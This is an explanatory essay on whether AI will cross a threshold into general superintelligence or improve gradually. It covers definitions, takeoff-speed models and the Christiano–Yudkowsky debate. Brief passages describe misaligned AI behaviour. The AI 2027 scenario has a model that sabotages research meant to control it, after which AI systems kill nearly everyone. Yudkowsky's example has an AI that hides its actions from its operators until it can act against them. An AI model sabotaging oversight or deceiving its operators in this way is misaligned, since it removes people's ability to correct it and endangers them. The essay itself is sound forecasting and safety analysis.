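# Is there a clear threshold for general superintelligence, or will narrow superhuman systems come first?

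## What narrow, general and superhuman mean, and four kinds of threshold

General superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than people in virtually every field. AI systems that outdo the best human experts at a single task have existed for decades, but researchers disagree about whether and how AI will progress from these systems to general superintelligence. Some expect a threshold, a point past which AI becomes general and far stronger than people within a short time. Others expect steady progress, or a long period in which strong but specialised systems transform one field after another. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about words, because "general", "superhuman" and "threshold" each have several meanings.

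Machines were superhuman, in the sense of beating the best human experts at a given task, long before they were general. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) gives AlphaFold as an example of a narrow system with superhuman ability. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task. ChatGPT brought such models to the public in November 2022, and at first they did most things worse than a competent person. By the autumn of 2026 they were producing results that no person had. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),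 a survey by Google DeepMind researchers, lists a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

### AGI and superintelligence

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) dates from 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the original definition, which described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can take over almost any military or industrial work that needs human intelligence. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recalls that the word "general" distinguished AGI from the narrow programs of the time, which read zip codes or filtered spam. Definitions of AGI differed, but this did little harm while machines were far from meeting any of them.

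Definitions of AGI differ a good deal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Genewein and colleagues set the bar only at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is close to the most common usage and is the meaning to assume where no other is given. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are.

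The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Wilks (2019) explains that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom did allow for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* (2025) counts Deep Blue as one. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) instead calls such systems "savants", a class that includes both protein-folding predictors and pocket calculators.

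"Virtually all" also allows for some domains in which a superintelligence does not beat people. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives an example in which it beats them in 17 domains out of 20. In some domains, nobody can do better than a careful human. Arbital's *Superintelligent* points out that a superintelligence could not win at noughts and crosses against a person who plays correctly, so we can only require it to play perfectly.

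Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They compare it with a large group because one AI system can run as millions of copies at once. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because a team with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever pass the test. Nobody could run this contest, and they offer it as an informal yardstick. By this standard, a machine as good as a human expert at everything would still fall short of superintelligence.

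*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses "superhuman AI" to mean a system that is better overall than the smartest individuals across a wide range of difficult tasks. AlphaFold doesn't meet this definition, although it is superhuman in the ordinary sense.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a grid, now a common reference, that rates the depth of a system's performance separately from its breadth. It measures depth in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of writing includes only literate people.

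| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
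| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

A revision of September 2025 by Morris and colleagues renamed level 4 "Exceptional".

The debate is about the two bottom cells. A system can reach the last row on the narrow side without moving up on the general side. Setting a record on one task doesn't raise a general-purpose model's rating either, because each rating requires a minimum level of performance on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI, for example, must reach at least the 50th percentile on most of them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging and named mathematics among its weak subjects. Mathematics is now one of the strongest subjects of such models, so the right-hand column is out of date, but that change alone would not determine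 which row they belong in.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one row below the top, although each beat a champion. Genewein and colleagues, however, call AlphaGo superhuman. On Arbital's scale, a "weakly superhuman" system beats all humans most of the time, and a "strongly superhuman" one beats them all by a significant margin. Deep Blue won its match narrowly, by 3.5 points to 2.5. So even within one game, when a machine became superhuman depends partly on the definition used.

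Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must master, though they guess that the share is very high but probably not 100 percent. Their grid also gives breadth only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this, and their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several steps. Their objection seems right, because the grid classes both Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow, although Deep Blue mastered only chess and AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A model that excelled at all of mathematics and programming but failed at office work would also have no obvious place in the grid. If breadth comes in degrees, asking whether narrow or general systems will come first may amount to asking how broad a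 system will be when it begins to matter.

### Four things that people call a threshold

A *definition threshold* is a line that somebody has drawn, such as the median human on most cognitive tasks, or a line written into a law or contract. A system can cross one without anything changing in the world. Ability is jagged, meaning that a system can be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others, so it may satisfy one definition years before it satisfies the next. Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other people still placed it a decade or more away. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came even earlier, with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Systems can be well past a vague line even if they crossed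 it at no clear moment. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that chess programs reached human level on no particular day, but had passed it by the time they could crush the world champion.

A *capability threshold* is a jump in what AI can do, where the next system is much better than the earlier trend suggested. Unlike a threshold set by definition, it can only be identified by comparison with a trend. Capability that rises slowly and evenly will eventually cross any defined level without a jump.

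The *feedback threshold* is the point at which each round of AI improving AI leads to another at least as large, without extra human effort. Bostrom describes such a process, called an intelligence explosion, in which a "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is faster than the one before, until weeks or even hours are enough to reach superintelligence. Below the threshold, AI can still speed up research, as better computers do, but the gains die away unless people keep adding to them. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI models already help to produce better training data for their successors. If so, some feedback already exists, and the dispute is over how strong it is.

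An *impact threshold* is a sudden change in the economy, in science or in who holds power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, argue that no level of capability would produce one, because businesses and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion clearly showed that it worked and which quickly affected the war and world politics. Morris and colleagues, however, write that achieving Competent AGI may bring rapid social change. Genewein and colleagues suggest a series of transformations across many areas of science and technology rather than one large step. OpenAI's charter mixes definition with impact, because whether a machine outperforms people at most paid work depends partly on what work people allow it to do. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a system cannot replace a medical researcher if society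 forbids it to experiment on patients.

These thresholds need not be crossed at the same time, as OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 illustrates. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, ties the claim to the wording of OpenAI's charter. Brockman had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

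Even if Brockman is right that Astra crossed a definition threshold, its capability may not have jumped. Brockman spoke of a "generational leap", but Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone. That is one user's impression, and only a comparison with the trend of earlier models could settle the question. Other AI models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which is part of a feedback loop but not evidence that the loop can run by itself. Astra could hardly have had a transformative economic impact on the day it met the definition, because it went first to a limited set of organisations.

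Self-improving AI might also arrive before AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this, though they doubt that AI research can speed up without limit. A system that was superb at designing and training AI models but poor at nearly everything else could set off an intelligence explosion while still narrow.

### Continuity and speed

Whether progress has jumps is a separate question from how long it takes. *Continuity assumptions* illustrates this with two drawings of a cliff. One is a step, where the line jumps from low to high with nothing in between. The other is a very steep slope, which looks like a step from far away but passes through every height in between.

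Some simple mathematics shows how steep a slope without jumps can be. Let *x* stand for the capability of AI. If *x* grows at a constant percentage rate, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to *x*, as it might when better AI does better AI research, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and the solution is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*).

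This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula goes to infinity at the time *t* = 1/(*kx*₀). If that time is ten years away, capability doubles after five years, again two and a half years later, and again fifteen months after that. After nine years it is ten times its starting value, and eleven months later it is a hundred times. Growth is continuous throughout, with no jump. Real systems run into limits, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S well before infinity, though nobody knows where. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, calls this kind of growth a "fast continuous takeoff", where takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

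The usual labels confuse the two questions. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration alone. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one lasts months or years. Later writers called the scenario without jumps "slow", even though it might bring superintelligence at an earlier date because useful intermediate systems would already be speeding up the work. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label for this reason. A jump can also have slow consequences, if a laboratory makes a sudden advance and then fails for ten years to build on it.

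Without jumps, weaker versions of a dangerous system appear first, and people can learn from them. But if the whole transition takes a few months, they may not learn fast enough. CeSIA warns that the usual cycle of testing and fixing faults could fail in a fast takeoff.

### The main positions

Some people, among them Yudkowsky and Soares, expect a threshold. They think AI will at some point acquire whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees, and that AI far beyond human ability may follow soon after. Others expect continuous progress, a view associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They think each system will be somewhat better than the last, and that AI will already have changed the world before superintelligence arrives, even if the whole process is fast. A third group expects specialised superhuman AI to transform particular fields well before any single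 system surpasses people in every field, if one ever does. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) challenges the idea of a single scale, whether that is the human level or a formal measure such as the Legg-Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable tasks. It argues that human intelligence is itself a bundle of specialised abilities, and that there is no reason to treat it as the natural benchmark for machines to pass.

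## The case for a threshold

The argument that machines could suddenly become far more intelligent than people is nearly as old as AI research. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided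 that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that many later quotations omit.

The 1959 version requires less of the machine than the 1965 definition, under which it must outperform everyone at everything. Yet Good's argument uses only one of the machine's skills, designing machines. Benthall (2017) makes the same observation about Bostrom's argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, noting that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that help raise intelligence.

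Good did not work out how large the improvements would be or how long each of them would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could be slow even if it never ends.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book tries to fill this gap. Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

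Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires.

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort applied to making a machine more intelligent, to rise in two stages. It rises first when a machine reaches human level and attracts money and researchers. It rises again after what he calls the crossover, when most of the machine's further improvement comes from its own work and each gain helps it make the next. He also thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, may stay level or fall. A last key insight might arrive when everything else is ready, a machine of human ability might quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could buy far more hardware. He concludes that takeoff will probably last between minutes and years, though he does not exclude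 decades.

Benthall turns this into a small model. Let the system's own contribution to the effort be *αI*, where *I* is its intelligence, and let people contribute a fixed amount *β*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

d*I*/d*t* = (*αI* + *β*)/*k*.

The crossover comes at *I* = *β*/*α*, where the two contributions are equal. Growth is exponential on both sides of that point, with no break in the curve. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the growth rate levels off and *I* climbs in a straight line, even when the system does nearly all the work on itself. A crossover is therefore not enough for an explosion, which depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty.

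Benthall expects difficulty to limit self-improvement. A system that predicts the world can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to interact with the world to get better data. This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent merely by rewriting its own code. It is weaker when applied to an AI company, which can buy hardware and collect data while its models improve the software.

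Grace doubts that the crossover is near. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, a company's product has to do a large part of the company's own work. Few products come close, but a model that writes code and runs experiments does much of what AI researchers do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, adds a reason the change could be abrupt. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained its first automated researcher can immediately run a great many copies.

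Grace also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up a technology, as Bostrom assumes. Public funding for renewable energy jumped around 1980 and later fell back, but the technologies' progress had surprisingly little relation to this funding. This is only one case, and the added input was money rather than cheap copies of skilled researchers.

### The analogy with nuclear criticality

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a quantity can rise smoothly while its consequences change completely. They note that AI progress looks smooth by some measures. For example, METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows roughly exponentially.

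Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If it is 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to practically none after a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, they grow to about 21 million. Adding a little uranium raises the factor smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing the physics of each collision.

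For AI, the corresponding factor would be the size of each improvement relative to the one that made it possible. The feedback threshold is the point where this factor passes one. The analogy shows that AI could cross this threshold without a jump in capability, but it doesn't show that fast progress would follow. Neutron generations are extremely short, whereas a new AI model takes months. At a factor of 1.01 and six months per round, improvements would take about 70 rounds, or 35 years, to double in size. A quick takeoff needs a factor well above one, or rounds that get much shorter.

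The analogy also suggests some warning. Below criticality, a chain reaction still multiplies neutrons from outside. With a factor *m* below one, each of them leads to 1/(1 − *m*) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 2 at a factor of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. If AI research worked this way, the benefit from AI assistance would grow steeply before the process could sustain itself, and anyone measuring it could see the threshold coming. But if one new model took the factor from 0.5 to 1.5, there would be little warning.

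### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has already crossed at least one threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why they can reach the moon. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually, but a huge gap in achievement opened quickly on the timescale of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this happened with brains, it can probably happen with AI.

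They don't claim to know what made the difference. It might have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts, several abilities that all had to be good enough at once, or something nobody has thought of. So they say nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar point. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or getting there might take a new architecture and a decade of research.

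Size alone looks like a poor candidate for the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That growth is equivalent to repeating the proportional increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human five or six times. The models became far more useful, but none of those increases produced a gap like the one between humans and other apes.

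Paul Christiano replied in a 2018 essay that evolution had not been selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. Richard Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes it at length. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so evolution had hardly selected for ability in them. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Once such abilities became useful, they improved fast. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

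AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and have strong financial reasons to look for anything that helps, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise without a leap. He doesn't see humans' rise to dominance as a counterexample, because evolution was always selecting for fitness, which is quite different from a species' dominance of the world.

The disagreement then depends on how much developers overlook. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* grants that simple changes probably did turn apes into humans, and says the question is whether AI developers would miss such changes. In a follow-up to their long 2021 debate on takeoff, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano pictures a world in which everybody knows the route to AGI, knows that it is profitable, and has already taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky thinks the real world is much less competent, citing its lack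 of preparation for Covid-19, and that one project could find an important idea that the others had missed.

Christiano's reply seems strong for products and commercial skills, because many well-funded companies now compete to improve them. It is less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to improve. By his own reasoning, a trait can change very quickly when the process is optimising for something else, and training for one skill can bring others with it. For instance, a model that learns to write software also learns much of what a hacker needs.

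### What language models inherited

Another difficulty for the analogy is that early humans had to build up language and science from nothing, whereas language models learn from the written record of both. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that human history is no guide here, because humans sped up by removing a bottleneck that AI developers never had. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its genes pass on almost none of it. Culture let humans pass on much more, so knowledge began to accumulate faster. AI developers can already train each model on whatever data they have, including the output of earlier models.

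Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. One of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance has weakened in the same way. He thought a machine of human ability might leap ahead by reading the internet. A commenter on Grace's guide asked why it wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human ability, as language models have done.

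How much of the analogy still holds depends on why humans pulled ahead. If the cause was accumulated culture, AI has already received most of the benefit, and the comparison gives little reason to expect another leap. If people also became much better at reasoning as individuals, training on their writing does not guarantee the same ability, and a threshold could still lie ahead. A third possibility is a threshold in how models learn. They have inherited the results of human culture but not fully the way people add to it, because what a model works out in one task does not usually change the model. An AI that kept learning from its work and shared the results among its copies would accumulate knowledge much as human societies do, only faster. On balance, the analogy is still a reason to think that a small change in a mind can have large effects, but it is poor evidence that AI is close to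 such a change.

### One missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares name continual learning and long-term memory as candidates for what AI is missing. They suggest that such gaps may hold AI back in a way they never did humans, and that when developers close them, the system's other abilities may "click" together. On this view, uneven abilities do not show that general superintelligence is far off, since one weakness could make a system fail at a job even if it is superhuman at most of what the job requires.

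A small gain in reliability could greatly increase the share of long projects an AI can finish. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 37 percent of such projects. If better memory lets it catch most of its mistakes and raises its success rate on each step to 99.9 percent, it will finish 90 percent, even though its knowledge and its skill at each kind of step have barely changed.

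In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the field has a good record of removing obstacles. Computers struggled for decades to tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars, until the neural network AlexNet far outperformed earlier systems in 2012. AlphaZero later extended AlphaGo's algorithm to other games. The transformer, a design from 2017, led to chatbots that could hold a conversation. In July 2025, AI models' remaining weaknesses included long-term memory and consistent planning, as seen when they played the video game Pokémon. If fixing these weaknesses is not enough, Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to move on to the next obstacle.

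This record is better evidence for continued progress than for one last advance that crosses the threshold. Each of those advances removed a real obstacle but left others. Models have also improved at long tasks since 2025, as the two-week translation of a 500,000-line program shows, without becoming better than people at everything. The missing-piece argument could still be true, but it is hard to test because its supporters can respond to any such case by saying that the last piece is still to come.

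Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion does not depend on a threshold. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that this requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, even if it improves slowly. A threshold matters to them because it would shorten the time to react. They say that if people wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, there may be very little time left.

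### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed story of a feedback threshold. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. By January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace, and China steals a copy of it in February. Agent-2 trains continuously, each day on data that the previous day's version produced.

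In March two breakthroughs lead to Agent-3, a richer form of working memory than written notes and a more efficient way for the model to learn from its own best solutions. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still take time and the model is weaker at choosing which to run. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It designs Agent-5, which is far beyond the best researchers and can quickly teach itself other fields.

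The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. For each, it estimates how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or extra computing power for training.

| Milestone | Better than the best humans at | Date in the story | Speed-up from AI | Median time to the next milestone without AI help |
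|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | programming for AI research | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | all of AI research, by a vast margin | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task, by a vast margin | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

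In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises steeply here, since each stage would take people about five times as long as the one before. The explosion still happens in the forecast because the AI's contribution grows even faster. This answers Benthall's objection in principle, but only if the estimated speed-ups are about right, and they rely heavily on intuition. For the last step without AI help, the 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

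The order of the scenario's milestones matters as much as their dates, which have been revised several times. In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman first at programming, then at AI research as a whole, and only then at everything. Narrow superhuman systems do come first, but they are the most advanced AI for only nine months.

That period could be much longer if programming skill does not lead easily to research skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly so. They give a 55 percent chance that it mainly lacks the right training, and a 30 percent chance that the gap is a scientific problem, such as how to learn from much less data. In that last case, the unsolved problem would delay the explosion just when the feedback seemed about to start.

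The scenario has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down after Agent-4, which has goals of its own, sabotages research meant to control it. In the ending the authors thought more likely, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, AI systems gradually take charge of the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and, with some luck, keeps control.

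Eli Lifland, a co-author, has since described a wider range of speeds. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP episode 50), Lifland gives a median of two years from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Lifland focuses less on slow takeoffs, partly because people would still have time to respond.

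## The case for continuous progress

A takeoff that lasts several years leaves room for many generations of AI, each somewhat better than the last, so there may be no single system that stands out. People who expect this kind of continuous progress agree on little else. Some think the whole change will take a few years, while others think it will take decades and doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea.

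The debate over whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden is older than language models. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about it in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which inventions build on one another over decades and no single day marks the change. He also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. The best-known later defence of gradual change, Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", does not depend on how AI is built.

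### Slightly worse versions come first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build. He adds that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much. If both claims are true, growth should pass through something like 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. Christiano thinks the history of technology supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He likewise argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

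Whether weaker AI transforms the world first also affects who would be in control. In a sudden takeoff, the first laboratory to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and its safety methods would have to work on the first try. A gradual takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and governments time to get involved, but the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and states, with nobody in charge. Christiano was never certain whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual. At the time of the 2021 debate, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

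### The output-doubling test

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also predicted that it will double over a complete eight-year interval before it first doubles within two years. Output that doubles in *T* years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 per year.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
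|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years. Suppose it grew by 3 percent a year until a laboratory built a superintelligence, and then doubled in the following year. Output would have doubled over any four-year period that included that year, but not over any that ended before it began, so Christiano's prediction would fail.

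Now suppose that growth is 3 percent in one year and the rate doubles every year after that, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 percent. Over the four years from 6 to 48 percent, output multiplies by about 2.2, and it has not yet doubled within a single year. The prediction holds, even though growth goes from ordinary rates to annual doubling in about six years. Christiano called this kind of path a slow takeoff.

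Exceptions to the pattern are rare in history. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only possible exceptions it found were before 3000 BC, so growth during the Industrial Revolution fits the pattern on a longer timescale.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage comments on the essay, written in September 2021, form the first part of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objects mainly to the second premise, arguing that a precursor can contain 95 percent of a technology and have much less than 10 percent of its impact. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Nobody launched a currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got a tenth of its transactions.

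He also argues that small differences in ability can have large effects because of the circumstances in which an AI acts. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing. It will wait, because they would catch it. A slight improvement that lets it hide everything may then change its behaviour completely, from waiting to acting against them.

Yudkowsky expects AI to become able to drive cars and design vaccines well before it is superintelligent, but he thinks regulation will keep this from raising output much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. He therefore expects growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone, with no boom beforehand.

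The points about concealment and regulation are good objections to the test. They don't settle whether AI's abilities rise smoothly, but they show that world output might not reflect the rise. The objection about precursors seems weaker. Much of Bitcoin's size comes from the number of people who use it, which can magnify a small difference in design, whereas a model that writes software is useful even to its first customer. ChatGPT found a large market while it was still worse than a competent person at most tasks, as Christiano's argument would predict. World output has shown no comparable change, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction, but it also fits Christiano's if AI is not yet powerful enough.

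Astral Codex Ten illustrates how both could be right with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Each jump takes one year, so a graph of the growth rate would show nothing unusual about the second.

### Davidson's model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, quantified the gradual view. His model places every AI system on a single scale, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. Davidson guessed that a system able to do all the jobs would need between ten times and a billion times as much adjusted computing power as one able to do 20 percent, most likely about 10,000 times.

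Two kinds of feedback speed up AI progress. Impressive AI attracts investment, and AI takes over a growing share of AI research. Davidson illustrates the second with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. Davidson supposes that by the time AI can do the research itself, the next doubling is 100 times harder and takes 4 million years of work. The computers that trained such an AI could then run about 100 million copies of it, which would do that work in a few weeks.

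Davidson's central estimate was that AI would go from being intelligent enough to do 20 percent of jobs to 100 percent in three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. Companies would take longer to put it to use. The estimate also depends on bottlenecks. If most progress has to wait for experiments to finish or for new chip factories, the millions of extra researchers will be idle much of the time.

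The model predicted that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034 and that human-level AI would arrive in the early 2040s. Those dates now look wrong. The model also can't be used to determine whether there will be a jump, because it assumes that ability follows adjusted computing power. It doesn't account for the possibility that somebody discovers a much better kind of AI.

### Falling prices

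Change could also come in stages because AI gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Universities, then small firms, then individuals could afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now, even if the best models stopped improving.

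They call this cognitive industrialisation, and it is part of why they expect a series of transformations instead of one step. It requires no new ability, so no single moment would mark its arrival. They mention exceptions. In cyber-defence, for example, last year's model may be useless against an attacker who has this year's, and newer models may need far more computing power. They also allow that AGI may have no more effect than the internet or smartphones did, at a pace societies can adapt to.

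### AI as normal technology

That last possibility comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the main statement of the slow version of continuous progress. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did electricity and the internet, which the essay also counts as normal technologies despite their importance, and that institutions will shape AI's effects.

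Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use across the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for instance, may wait years before relying on a diagnostic model that already works in the laboratory. Economic effects appear only in the last stage, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if invention is fast.

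This reasoning underlies their claim that AGI is not a milestone. They expect people to stay in control of much more advanced AI, and expect controlling it to make up a growing part of many jobs. They present this as their median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what comes afterwards.

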